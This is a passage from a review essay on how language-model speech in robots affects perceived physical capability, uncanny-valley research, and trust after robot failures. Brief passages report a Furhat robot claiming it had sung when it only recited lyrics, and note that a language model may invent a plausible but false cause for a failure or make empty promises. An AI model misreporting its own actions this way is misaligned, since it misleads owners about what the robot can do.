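A later experiment, *See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025), used such an arm. For 29 people the arm only confirmed their requests, and for another 29 it also made small talk generated by GPT-4o. It spent about the same time working in both groups. People reported much more rapport with the chatty arm, and most of them kept talking to it after asking for the last part, but they were no keener to work with it over a longer period. The researchers did not ask what else people thought the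 arm could do. If they had added Cha and colleagues' list of chores to the final questionnaire, they could have tested whether a language model's small talk changes what people think a working robot can physically do.

### The missing experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied a language model's fluency and a robot's physical success independently. Such an experiment would need at least four groups, one for each combination of fluent or halting speech and success or failure at a physical task.

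Several recent studies compared language-model speech with scripted speech but did not vary whether the robot succeeded at physical tasks. In *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a robot guided people through a task by speaking and pointing at objects. Ratings of confidence were higher with the language model than with the script (5.6 against 4.4), but no other usability measure differed significantly. *Evaluating Efficiency and Engagement in Scripted and LLM-Enhanced Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) made the same comparison with a Nao robot that gave people instructions on behalf of a robotic forklift. *AI or Human?* (2025) varied the robot's physical behavior, but only in how much it moved. The robot either approached people and carried a package to a drop-off point, or stayed where it was and held out an arm for the package.

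The closest design is the robot-dog experiment by Manor and colleagues, which varied the dog's skill and attentiveness independently. The interviews suggest how social behaviour can change people's opinion of a robot's other abilities. Among people whose dog had been attentive but had searched badly, 68 per cent of those who discussed its reliability still described high trust. One said, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is". Manor and colleagues also cite their own earlier experiment with a robot that resembled a desk lamp. When the robot leaned towards people and looked at them as they talked about their plans, people took this as a sign that it could handle complex tasks. This suggests that speech is only one of several social cues that can make a robot seem more capable.

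The missing experiment would be hard to run. A language model answers each person differently, so researchers cannot easily keep the conversation the same while they change what the robot's arm does. The robot must also fail on cue in one condition and succeed every time in the other, which is difficult if it drops things at random. Cha and colleagues avoided both problems by filming a script, but their participants only watched someone else talk to the robot.

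### Why speech might affect opinions of the body

The explanation Cha and colleagues had in mind when they designed their study was anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things. An adult who can discuss a basketball game can also think and plan, and can usually carry a plate. People with little experience of robots may judge them by what they know of humans, and assume that a robot that talks well can do these other things too. People can also make the reverse inference, from a robot's body to its speech. *Warning*, a paper about the expectations that robot designs create, gives the example of someone who sees a humanoid and assumes that it can hold a conversation.

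Human-like features can raise trust in a machine's practical skill. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested this with a self-driving car in *The Mind in the Machine*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust*, people trusted the more human-like car more, had a calmer heart-rate response during a simulated accident and blamed the car less for it. The researchers argued that technology seems more competent when it seems to have a human-like mind. Seeming to have a human-like mind is close to seeming intelligent, so the experiment doesn't separate anthropomorphism from a more general impression of intelligence.

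On that second account, listeners conclude from good conversation that the robot is clever, and they expect a clever machine to be good at most things, whether or not it resembles a person. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes a "general intelligence bias" from earlier experiments, in which people treated AI agents as a single, unified intelligence even after seeing evidence against this.

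Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2022), in *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots*, found some support for this account. They showed 227 people videos of Epi, a humanoid robot that turned its head either towards an object or in a random direction. In one experiment the robot then recited facts about the object, and in another it stayed silent. Looking the wrong way significantly reduced trust only in the silent robot. Participants also rated the speaking robot 0.8 to 0.9 points higher for intelligence on a five-point scale. A physical fault thus seemed to reduce trust less when the robot sounded knowledgeable.

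But Krantz and colleagues had to compare two separate experiments. The people who heard the robot speak were younger, with an average age of 27 compared with 39 for the others, and had been told that the study was about the robot's voice, so they may have paid little attention to its head. Finding a significant effect in one experiment but not in another also does not show that the two effects differ.

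Soh and colleagues' experiment with the Fetch robot is evidence against the idea that people form a single general impression of a robot's ability. If participants had simply thought of the robot as clever, they should have distinguished less between kinds of task than they did.

A third explanation, which Cha and colleagues suggested after seeing their results, is that people may consider physical chores trivial. Almost anyone can take out the rubbish, but holding a conversation seems to require real intelligence, so a robot that can converse should also be able to do chores. Soh and colleagues found the same reasoning from hard tasks to easy ones among physical tasks. A listener could reason this way without thinking of the robot as human.

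Fiction may also have taught people to associate a talking robot with an able one. Cha and colleagues note that most people know robots mainly from films and books, and Pagliarani and colleagues argue that decades of fiction have similarly taught audiences to see competence in the outline of an armoured humanoid.

### Telling the explanations apart

Cha and colleagues found that speech affected ratings of a robot's physical capability, but physical failure did not significantly affect ratings of its social capability. That second result doesn't favour any of the explanations. If people had formed only a general impression of the robot's intelligence, a dropped meal should have lowered its social ratings too. But silent robots already scored only 2.02 out of 7 for social capability, which left little room for a lower score, and people who watched a speaking robot had heard it talk, so they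 didn't need to infer how well it could converse from how well it handled objects.

New experiments could separate them, because they make different predictions about when speech should raise perceived physical capability:

| Change to the experiment | If people see the robot as human-like | If people see it as generally intelligent | If people think chores are easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot shows its words on a screen instead of speaking | Effect shrinks | Little change | Little change |
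| The robot solves a hard equation instead of chatting | Effect shrinks | Effect stays or grows | Effect stays or grows |
| Viewers first learn how difficult grasping is for robots | Little change | Little change | Effect shrinks |
| Viewers rate feats that few people can manage, such as lifting a wardrobe alone | Effect shrinks | Little change | Effect shrinks |

All three explanations may be partly true, in which case several of these changes would reduce the effect without removing it. Researchers would need separate ratings for each task to see the pattern in the last row. Comparing people's estimates with tests of the robot, as Pagliarani and colleagues propose, would show whether speech makes those estimates less accurate or just higher.

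It is also unclear whether the 2015 result still holds. Few people then had met a machine that could keep up a conversation, so a robot that chatted about basketball may have seemed very advanced. Many people now use chatbots and know that software can talk well without a body, so they may infer less about a robot's physical abilities from its speech. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* also reports that people tend to see voice assistants as specialists rather than all-purpose helpers. However, the person who overestimated the robot in the pipe-building study had expected more of it because artificial intelligence had become so popular. Repeating Cha and colleagues' experiment with today's viewers would need little more than new videos and a questionnaire.

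## Does a mismatch between voice and body make a robot eerie?

If a fluent voice in a clumsy body made people uneasy, they might be less likely to expect too much of the robot. Researchers have studied a related kind of unease, known as the uncanny valley, for decades. Their experiments show that some mismatches make artificial characters eerie, mostly when one feature looks or sounds more human than another. Very few experiments have examined the gap between what a robot says and what it can do.

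### Mori's valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until they look almost human and start to feel cold and eerie. People warm to them again only when they can hardly tell them from a person. On a graph of affinity against human likeness, this fall and recovery form a valley. Mori placed industrial robots at the low end of the scale and toy robots near the first peak. He put prosthetic hands in the valley, because a hand that looks real at first becomes eerie once people realise it is artificial. He also expected movement to make the peaks higher and the valley deeper.

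In *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs point out that Mori based his uncanny valley graph on personal experience and conjecture. His word for affinity, *shinwakan*, has no direct English equivalent, so researchers have measured it as familiarity, likability or eeriness. These measures can give different results, since people may dislike an ugly vacuum cleaner without finding it eerie.

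Later researchers proposed more specific explanations. According to the category account, people feel uneasy when they cannot tell whether something is human or artificial. According to the perceptual mismatch account, they feel uneasy when some features are more human than others, as when a realistic face has artificial eyes. The mismatch account is easier to apply to a talking robot such as Pepper, because people can see that it is a machine, whatever its voice sounds like.

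### Mismatched faces and voices

Mitchell and colleagues (2011) tested the mismatch account by pairing a robot's face and a human face with both a synthetic voice and a human voice. People found the mismatched pairs (the robot with the human voice and the human with the synthetic voice) eerier than the matched ones. But Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, caution that the experiment used only one robot and one person, so something peculiar to either may have affected the result. A master's thesis at Indiana University, *The audio/visual mismatch and the uncanny valley* (2011), reported the same effect, but one of Mitchell's co-authors worked there, so the thesis may not be independent evidence.

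Kätsyri and colleagues began with 550 search results and found 17 articles that tested some version of the uncanny valley properly. They then counted how many studies supported each version:

| Hypothesis | Studies in support |
|---|---|
| Almost-human characters are the least liked, however designers vary the likeness | 1 of 8 |
| People generally prefer more human-like characters | 7 of 9 |
| Characters on the boundary between human and artificial are the least liked | 0 of 2 |
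| Characters that mix human and artificial features are eerie | 4 of 4 |
| Odd features, such as huge eyes, are worse on realistic faces | 3 of 4 |

They concluded that the uncanny valley exists only under specific conditions, including mismatched features. But of the four studies that supported mismatch, only Mitchell's experiment involved mismatched voices. Two others combined eyes and faces that differed in realism, and the fourth asked people about machines with feelings.

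*A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) later combined 247 results from 72 studies and estimated a large average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. Distorted faces produced the largest effect, at 1.46. Swapping human and synthetic voices was one of the ten techniques it distinguished, but not one of the four it listed as having the largest effects. The average does not contradict Kätsyri and colleagues, because people can react strongly to distorted faces and carefully chosen androids without reacting to most other designs.

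Mara and colleagues combined 131 evaluations from 49 studies with 3,556 participants, and included only real robots or photographs and videos of them. People liked robots more as human likeness rose from low to medium, but too few studies had used very human-like robots to show whether liking then fell. Most robots with language models, including Nao and Pepper, look plainly mechanical and would fall well short of the human likeness at which Mori's valley begins.

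Chattopadhyay and MacDorman (2016), in *Familiar faces rendered strange*, give another reason to expect less unease about mechanical robots. When they made some parts of an image less realistic than others, people and animals looked eerie but objects did not. If the same is true of voices, a human voice should be more disturbing from a lifelike android than from an industrial arm. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* tested nine theories of the uncanny valley and favoured an account based on configural processing, which is how people perceive the arrangement of features in a face or other familiar object. That account explains little about voices, because a voice does not change the arrangement of a robot's features.

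### Moore's model of conflicting cues

Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, published a mathematical model of the uncanny valley in 2012. Ueyama (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of the Uncanny Valley Effect*, restated its equations and chose values for them to simulate how autistic children respond to robots.

The model describes an observer who estimates how human something is, from 0 for a complete machine to 1 for a person. The observer considers two categories equally likely. In Ueyama's version, the human category is narrow, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A broad background category covers everything else, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

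Each cue, such as a face or a voice, has a true position S on the scale, which the observer perceives with some uncertainty σ<sub>S</sub>. The observer first works out how likely the cue is to belong to each category C, using Bayes' theorem:

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / P(S)

Here P(S | C) is a normal distribution around the category's mean μ<sub>C</sub>, with variance σ<sub>C</sub>² + σ<sub>S</sub>². The observer then estimates the cue's human likeness H by adding up the following over both categories:

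E(H | S) = Σ P(C | S) × (σ<sub>C</sub>²S + σ<sub>S</sub>²μ<sub>C</sub>) / (σ<sub>C</sub>² + σ<sub>S</sub>²)

The fraction is a weighted average of the cue and the category's mean. The less certain the observer is about the cue, the further the estimate moves towards the mean. The model calls the size of this shift the displacement:

D(S) = E(H | S) − S

If an observer's estimates of two cues shift by different amounts, the cues are in conflict. The model measures this perceptual tension, V, as the variance of the displacements, which for two cues is ((D<sub>1</sub> − D<sub>2</sub>) / 2)². Affinity is then familiarity minus tension:

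F(S) = P(S) − αV

P(S) represents how common such a cue is in the observer's experience, and α, which Ueyama set at 150, is the observer's sensitivity to conflict. The overall response is the average of F for the two cues.

Suppose a robot's face and voice are both at 0.7 on the scale, and the observer can judge the face precisely (σ<sub>S</sub> = 0.05) but the voice only roughly (σ<sub>S</sub> = 0.2). Ueyama used these two uncertainties but did not assign them to faces and voices. The observer is almost sure that the face is not human and estimates it at 0.698. The observer gives the voice a 49 per cent chance of being human, which raises the estimate for the voice to 0.825. The displacements are −0.002 and +0.125, so V is 0.0040 and the penalty αV is 0.60. Subtracting this penalty from the average familiarity of 0.52 gives an affinity of −0.08.

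The same calculation for other robots produces the valley:

| Robot | Face seems | Voice seems | Familiarity | Penalty | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and voice both at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Face and voice both at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| Face and voice both at 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.14 | 0.01 | 2.13 |
| Face at 0.2, voice at 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

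(Familiarity can exceed 1 because it is a probability density.)

The last row, a mechanical face with a perfectly human voice, is a problem for the model. Mitchell and colleagues found this sort of mismatch eerie, but the equations give it almost no penalty, because each cue fits easily into its own category and neither estimate shifts much. Yet *Whither the Priors for (Vocal) Interactivity?* (Moore, 2022) gives a mechanical face with a human-like voice as an example of the conflict that the model covers. A different model, which measured the variance of the two estimates instead of their displacements, would penalise this robot heavily.

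As stated, Ueyama's equations mainly explain unease at the boundary between human and artificial, where the evidence is weakest. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* notes that in experiments with blended faces, ambiguous faces near the human end of the scale produced positive feelings. The depth of the valley also depends on the value chosen for α. If α were 100 instead of 150, affinity would still dip around 0.7 but stay above zero.

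In Honda (2026), *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, greater uncertainty about what the observer sees makes the dip in familiarity shallower. The framework is meant to help designers use computers to evaluate and improve a humanoid's appearance and behaviour.

### The habitability gap and the matching rule

In *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?*, Moore (2016) connected the uncanny valley to a practical problem with talking machines. He discussed a curve by the speech technologist Mike Phillips that shows how easy a speech system is to use as it accepts freer language. Usability rises at first, but it collapses once users no longer know what they can say. Moore called this drop the habitability gap. Customers know what to say to a coffee robot that understands only "small", "large" and "cancel", but they have to guess with one that appears to understand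 anything. Moore cited a survey from the early years of Siri in which 13 per cent of people used such an assistant daily and 46 per cent had tried one once and given up. Those who gave up blamed inaccuracy and a lack of privacy, so the habitability gap was probably not the only reason.

Moore noticed that Phillips's curve had almost the same shape as Mori's and suggested that both had the same cause. The resemblance is weak evidence of a shared cause, because usability and affinity are different quantities. Someone who cannot work out what to say to a robot may be annoyed without finding it eerie.

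Moore derived a rule for designers from the supposed common cause. A machine's looks, voice, behaviour and intelligence should match, and its least capable aspect should set the level for the others. *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (Moore, 2019) applied this rule to voices. The apparent length of the vocal tract should suit the device's size, the timbre should suit its material, and the complexity of its sentences should suit its cognitive ability. Moore quoted the interface designer Bruce Balentine's advice that "it is better to be a good machine than a bad person".

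The rule is meant both to prevent eeriness and to stop users from overestimating the machine, which Moore thought human-like voices encouraged them to do. A design could achieve either aim without the other.

### Should a robot sound like a robot?

Mitchell's experiment supports using a robotic voice to avoid eeriness. There is also evidence that a robot's voice affects what people expect of its body. In *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, listeners who heard a more realistic robot voice imagined a more human-looking robot and were more likely to give it a real human name. Someone who hears such a voice from the next room might therefore imagine that the robot has hands when it doesn't.

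But those listeners also found the realistic voices more pleasant and less eerie than the mechanical ones. They had to imagine the robot, so they could not see any mismatch between its voice and its body. Ferstl (2021) provides a more direct test of Moore's rule, using animated characters whose voice, gestures and appearance varied in realism. The results suggested that designers should make voice and motion as realistic as possible, even if this creates a mismatch, while a less realistic appearance may be better. This is nearly the opposite of matching every aspect to the weakest one. However, the characters were virtual and did not have to handle physical objects.

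A robotic voice can therefore make users like the robot less. It may also make the robot harder to understand, especially for someone with hearing loss in a noisy kitchen. This depends on how the designer makes the voice robotic. Distortion and flat intonation would probably make speech harder to follow, but changing the pitch or timbre need not blur the consonants. None of these experiments compared what listeners thought a robot could do with what it could actually do, so they do not show whether a robotic voice makes expectations more accurate.

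Moore's premise about speech is also out of date. In 2016, speech recognition and dialogue software were so limited that a natural voice suggested far more ability than a machine had. He suspected that open-ended conversation with a machine might be impossible, because people rely on shared experience and on working out what others are thinking. Users now seldom need to learn which phrases a robot accepts if it uses a language model. Robots can still have trouble with timing, like the Furhat that kept interrupting older people.

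The habitability gap has moved from language to action. A user can get a sensible reply from a language-model robot to almost any request and still not know which requests its body can carry out. Read strictly, Moore's rule would hold every aspect of a robot to the level of its weakest. If the weakest is the body, a Furhat would be left with almost nothing to say and would lose the one thing it does well.

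Moore's more detailed advice fits such robots better but does not solve the problem. Following it, a small plastic robot with a strong language model would speak in complex sentences with a small, plastic-sounding voice. The sentences would suit its intelligence and the voice its casing, but neither would help a user guess whether it could carry a cup. The robot could say that it can lift a plate but not a kettle, which the sound of its voice cannot convey. Moore conceded in 2022 that the theory could not yet provide the criteria designers need.

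He also suggested studying how people talk to dogs. Owners can get a dog to do a great deal, such as fetch a ball, by speaking to it, even though it understands little of what they say. This works because they adapt their speech and do not expect the dog to answer. A Furhat robot with a language model, by contrast, can discuss a ball at length but cannot fetch one.

### Unease about apparent minds

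A robot can also unsettle people by seeming to think or feel, whatever it looks like. Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed that people find machines uncanny when they seem to have conscious experiences, and humans uncanny when they seem to lack them. According to Diel and colleagues, Gray and Wegner's materials included videos of an android, a written description of a supercomputer and a photograph of a man. The supercomputer had no human face or voice, so a mismatch between looks and voice cannot explain why the idea that it could feel unnerved people.

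Stein and Ohler (2017) separated the effect of a character's apparent mind from the effect of its looks by changing only what participants believed about it. Ninety-two participants watched the same virtual-reality scene, in which two characters had an emotional and sympathetic conversation. Some participants thought people controlled the characters, and others thought computers did. The researchers also varied whether the characters were supposedly following a script. The scene was eeriest for participants who believed the characters were autonomous artificial intelligences.

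This kind of unease is at least as relevant to language-model robots as Mori's is. A developer can give a plain plastic robot a persona that talks about being lonely, and the robot could then seem uncanny without looking at all human. Removing the claims about loneliness might help, but it isn't clear that a more robotic voice would. People have become much more used to software that talks about feelings since these experiments, so their reactions may have changed.

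Neither experiment examined physical ability. A robot that says it misses its owner may be eerie because it seems to have feelings, but the owner can't infer from this whether it drops things. The closest evidence on speech and movement comes from a single participant in Kim and colleagues' study, who found Pepper slightly creepy because of its gestures.

### A lifelike robot with a language model

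Nadine is a humanoid robot with a moving face and upper body, designed to look as much like a real woman as possible. In *Mitigating the Uncanny Valley Effect in Hyper-Realistic Robots*, Kang, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues (2025) placed Nadine in a lobby at the University of Geneva and connected it to GPT-4o mini. They removed its emotion system and long-term memory to focus on conversation. Students rated Nadine on sight, talked with it for an average of six minutes on any topic they chose, and then rated it again.

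| Average rating | Before talking | After talking |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2.90 | 3.71 |
| Approachable | 3.22 | 3.85 |
| Creepy | 3.46 | 2.91 |

All three changes were statistically significant, though the fall in creepiness was the smallest. Creepiness ratings for Nadine also varied more after the conversation (the standard deviation rose from 0.95 to 1.21), so it seems to have reassured some students much more than others.

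Students were more willing to keep talking to Nadine if they had found the conversation interesting or natural. Once the analysis took these into account, how human-like the conversation seemed made no reliable difference. This suggests that the conversation could have been just as attractive with less effort to make it sound human.

The experiment does not show that the language model made Nadine less creepy. No group talked to the robot through its older rule-based chatbot, and no group spent six minutes beside it without talking to it, so the students may have found it less creepy just because they got used to it. The paper gives the number of participants as 80, 58 and 68 in different places, although its statistics fit 68.

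If the language model did help, that would still fit the mismatch account. Nadine's face was already very humanlike, but its previous dialogue system was less so. Better conversation would have reduced the mismatch by improving the weaker aspect, whereas following Moore's rule would have meant making the face less realistic. In most robots that use language models, the body is the weaker aspect, so their builders have a different problem.

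For another experiment, described in *Talking Robots*, Li collected words that people associated with two robots, the childlike Buddy and the large humanoid Atlas. A language model used these words to create a "body image" for each robot, which affected how the robot talked. Li deliberately gave some robots the body image of the other. Robots with Atlas's body image seemed more human than those with Buddy's, whichever body they had. People also tended to see a robot as more animate, or more like a living thing, when its body image did not match its body.

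Li called this result counterintuitive. It is worrying for anyone who hopes users will notice when a robot misdescribes itself, because a small robot that talked as if it had a large body apparently seemed more alive, and people did not simply dismiss it as faulty. However, Li's conference abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. Animacy also differs from eeriness and perceived capability, so the result does not show that people believed what the robot implied about its body.

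### Does eeriness protect people from overtrust?

Eeriness develops too quickly to depend on what a robot can do. *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* found that a twentieth of a second was enough. In that time, a person can learn something about a robot's face but can't learn how well it grips objects. People who find a robot creepy may still keep their distance, which could prevent some accidents.

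The Nadine study suggests that any such protection would also be easy to lose. Students found the robot less creepy after a short conversation, although it had only shown that it could talk. If eeriness had been limiting their trust in its physical abilities, the conversation would have weakened that limit without giving them a reason to trust those abilities more. Kang and colleagues did not ask about trust, so this is a conjecture.

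Some evidence suggests that eeriness and trust are related. Mathur and Reichling (2016) showed people pictures of robot faces and asked how much money they would entrust to each robot. The uncanny valley appeared clearly in how much people liked the faces, but less consistently in how much money they entrusted. Entrusting money to a robot in a picture is also very different from letting a robot carry hot tea.

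Even if eeriness lowers trust, it may lower it in the wrong cases. In the earlier example, letting a robot carry a hot cup was worthwhile only if it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Suppose an eerie face lowers every owner's estimate by 20 percentage points. An owner who wrongly put a clumsy robot's success rate at 90 per cent would now put it at 70 and sensibly carry the cup. But an owner who correctly put a good robot's rate at 95 per cent would now put it at 75 and stop using it, even though it was reliable enough for the task.

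A robot that is not eerie would give its owner no warning that it acts less capably than it speaks, and builders have good reason to make robots like that. Liu and colleagues point out that a humanoid does not need a realistic face, as long as people can read its posture, gaze and way of approaching them. A robot with a friendly plastic head, a pleasant voice and working hands would probably avoid Mori's uncanny valley. Its conversation would also be the most likely to make people overestimate what its hands can do.

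## What happens when the robot falls short of its speech?

An owner who overestimates how well a robot can handle objects may not realize it until the robot first drops something. Cha and colleagues suspected that the robot's small talk made such a failure more disappointing, although the difference they saw may have been due to chance. Two Japanese researchers had already proposed a way to measure this kind of disappointment.

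### The adaptation gap

Komatsu and Yamada (2011), in *Adaptation gap hypothesis*, compared what users expect of a robot with what they think of it afterwards. They called the difference the adaptation gap:

AG = F<sub>after</sub> − F<sub>before</sub>

The gap is the ability a user perceives after an interaction (F<sub>after</sub>) minus the ability the user expected beforehand (F<sub>before</sub>). Komatsu and Yamada predicted that if the gap is negative, meaning the robot seems worse than expected, most people would be disappointed and stop using it. They predicted that people would want to continue if the gap is positive, and would regard the robot as just an instrument if there is no gap.

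Unlike the expectation gap, which depends on what the robot does, the adaptation gap depends on what users perceive. When the Furhat recited a song's lyrics and then said it had sung, a listener who believed this claim would have had an expectation gap but no adaptation gap. *Warning* likewise links disappointment to the moment a person notices a robot's limits. Someone who never notices them may keep trusting the robot too much.

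To test their hypothesis, Komatsu and Yamada had 20 students play a video game with 100 rounds. In each round, a gold coin lay under one of three hills, and a robot beside the player suggested which one. Half the students had AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which barked one, two or three times. The others had a Lego robot that beeped. A hidden experimenter operated both robots and made their suggestions correct 60 per cent of the time.

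Neither the type of robot nor the student's score in the game significantly affected how students' impressions of the robot changed. The direction of the adaptation gap did:

| | Positive gap (9 students) | Negative gap (10 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ability | 42.6% | 68.7% |
| Perceived ability | 63.4% | 51.0% |
| Adaptation gap | +20.8 | −17.7 |
| Change in impression (maximum score 63) | about +4.9 | about −3.4 |

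Komatsu and Yamada did not control what the students expected but sorted them by their gaps afterwards, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The paper is also unclear about how they measured ability. The percentages suggest that students estimated how often the robot would be right, but according to the text, the same questionnaire measured both ability and impressions. If so, the ability and impression results partly measure the same thing. Every student also played to the end, so the experiment did not test whether disappointed people stop using a robot. An earlier paper by Komatsu and Yamada, *Effects of Adaptation Gap on Users' Variation of Impression about Artificial Agents* (2009), reported the same pattern, possibly from the same data.

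The adaptation gap has also been proposed as an explanation for the uncanny valley, because a human-like appearance raises expectations that the robot then fails to meet. But people find such robots eerie quickly, before the robots have done anything, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

### Lowering expectations in advance

In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) led 24 people to expect a lot or a little from a robot, either AIBO or the toy dinosaur Pleo. People with low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent. This is direct evidence for the disappointment account, but the study had only about six people for each combination of robot and expectation. The robots were also mechanical pets, which could not raise expectations by talking.

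UC Santa Cruz's *robotic etiquette* describes an experiment in which Laurel Riek of the University of California, San Diego, had people hang a large banner with a mobile robot that made deliberate mistakes, such as dropping its end. Those who had heard that the robot might malfunction recovered from its errors more quickly. A similar warning could help the owner of a household robot, even if it didn't make the owner like the robot any better, because someone who expects the robot to drop a cup can keep clear of it.

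### One skill or the whole robot?

After a robot drops a cup, its owner might conclude that it has a poor grip or that it is bad at everything. Soh and colleagues' experiment with the Fetch robot suggests the owner is more likely to draw the narrower conclusion, since watching the robot do one task changed people's trust mostly in tasks of the same kind.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied repeated robot failures in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*. Fifty-four people each worked with TIAGo, a one-armed robot, to solve six tangram puzzles, in which flat pieces fill an outline. The robot failed by design in three of the puzzles. In a freezing failure, it stopped for 15 seconds while holding a piece. In a planning failure, it put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged. In a grasping failure, it didn't close its gripper fully and carried on as if it held the piece. Eighteen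 people saw the same kind of failure three times, and the other 36 saw each kind once.

After one puzzle without errors, people rated their trust in the robot at 6.66 out of 7 and its intelligence at 4.67 out of 5. After the first failure, these ratings fell to 5.69 and 4.19. People rated the robot as less intelligent when the second failure was of a new kind than when it repeated the first. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people can blame a repeated failure on one faulty part, while varied failures make the whole system seem unreliable.

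The evidence for this is thin. The difference in intelligence ratings was barely significant and had disappeared by the third failure, and trust did not differ significantly at either point. People also interpreted the same failure differently. One participant said the grasping failure "made the robot look like it was broken", while another thought it could pass for a mechanical issue.

A failure can also affect different kinds of trust. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), 14 people met a humanoid robot about 32 centimetres tall that an experimenter controlled remotely. After the robot did something intended to damage their trust, their moral trust in it fell significantly, but their trust in its performance did not (p = 0.07). With so few people, the study could have missed a fall in performance trust.

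A robot that drops a cup is clumsy, but if it has just told its owner that it can carry the cup, the owner may also feel misled. Nesset and colleagues, whose work Tabatabaei and colleagues review, found something similar with promises. When a robot promised to do better and then failed again, trust fell further than when it had not responded to its first failure. A language model can quickly produce such a promise whether or not the robot's grip will improve.

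### Explanations and apologies

An explanation that names the cause of a failure might stop people from blaming the whole robot. Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, using online videos of the robots Furhat and Pepper. A preliminary study with 200 people confirmed that a video of a robot performing perfectly in a restaurant could raise opinions of it, and that a video of it mishearing people and shutting down could lower them.

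In the main study, 415 people watched one of these videos and then saw the same robot make three mistakes in a museum. Both Furhat and Pepper looked the wrong way and talked over someone. Furhat's last mistake was becoming unintelligible, while Pepper's was dropping an object. For half of the viewers, the robot apologised after each mistake and gave a cause in one sentence. Pepper, for example, said the object had been too heavy.

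Explanations helped Furhat somewhat. Viewers who had first seen it perform badly were more satisfied with its explanations than those who had seen it perform well (3.56 versus 3.25 out of 5). Viewers also rated its ability to see, hear and understand more highly when it explained itself, but this result is weak because the four groups did not differ significantly overall. For Pepper, explanations made no significant difference to any of these ratings.

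When the robot gave no explanation, the restaurant video did not significantly affect how people rated either robot after its mistakes. Low expectations alone therefore did not make the failures look better, although Paepcke and Takayama's result might suggest that they would. But Yadollahi and colleagues did not ask about disappointment or general competence, so the two studies measured different things.

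The researchers suggest that dropping an object may have been too disruptive for a spoken explanation to help. But the two robots, Pepper and Furhat, had different bodies and jobs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the dropped object. The researchers also left out the questions about moving around and handling objects, because Furhat can do neither. The results therefore don't show whether viewers changed their minds about Pepper's physical capability.

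In the tangram experiment, people trusted TIAGo more after a grasping or planning failure if it acknowledged the problem in either of two ways than if it said nothing. Each participant saw three reactions from the robot. Once it ignored its mistake, once it said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing, and once it named the fault and apologised, and also corrected grasping and planning failures itself. The two kinds of acknowledgement did not differ significantly in their effect on trust. After the robot froze, none of the reactions made a reliable difference.

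Part of the benefit of acknowledging the mistake was probably practical. When the robot ignored its mistake, one participant said, "I didn't know what I should do next." The researchers had also told people beforehand that the robot could detect some of its own errors, so its silence fell short of expectations too.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a robot's apology restored only part of people's lost trust, and it improved their opinion of the robot's communication more than their opinion of its competence. Optimistic people were largely indifferent to apologies and accepted a single error as normal, while pessimistic people cared more about whether the robot corrected its mistake.

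A partial recovery may be the right result for trust calibration, because an apology doesn't improve a robot's grip. If an owner rightly trusts a robot less after it drops a cup, an apology that fully restored that trust would make the owner's judgement worse. An explanation can improve calibration if it gives the owner useful information, such as how much the robot can lift. In the studies by Yadollahi and Tabatabaei, researchers knew what had gone wrong and wrote the explanations in advance, whereas a language model might give a plausible but false cause.

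### Does speech soften a failure?

In experiments by Krantz and colleagues, looking the wrong way significantly reduced trust in the silent robot but not in the speaking one, which did not apologise or mention its mistake. If fluent speech raises expectations, a robot that talks well should disappoint people more when it fails, but these results seem to show the opposite.

Krantz and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in a robot after seeing a photograph of it and again after watching a short video. Participants never had the chance to use the robot or stop using it, so the study does not show whether speech keeps people from abandoning a robot after an error.

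The two experiments also gave the robot different jobs. Participants who heard it speak believed its job was to answer children's questions in a classroom, which it could do while looking the wrong way. The others believed the silent robot's job was to tell an operator which objects it saw, so looking the wrong way meant failing at that job. This could explain the difference in trust even if speech did nothing to protect trust.

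The intelligence ratings suggest that speech improved people's opinion of the robot without doing much to prevent a fall:

| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | Looked at the object | Looked elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking robot | 4.14 | 3.93 | −0.21 |
| Silent robot | 3.31 | 3.04 | −0.28 |

The fault lowered both robots' ratings by similar amounts, but the speaking robot started much higher, so even when it made a mistake, people thought it more intelligent than a silent robot that made none. Komatsu and Yamada likewise found that students' impressions after the game depended partly on their impressions beforehand. A fluent robot could therefore disappoint its owner and still be better liked than a silent one. The owner may then put up with more dropped cups, which is good for the manufacturer but may be bad for the owner.

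### When the conversation fails

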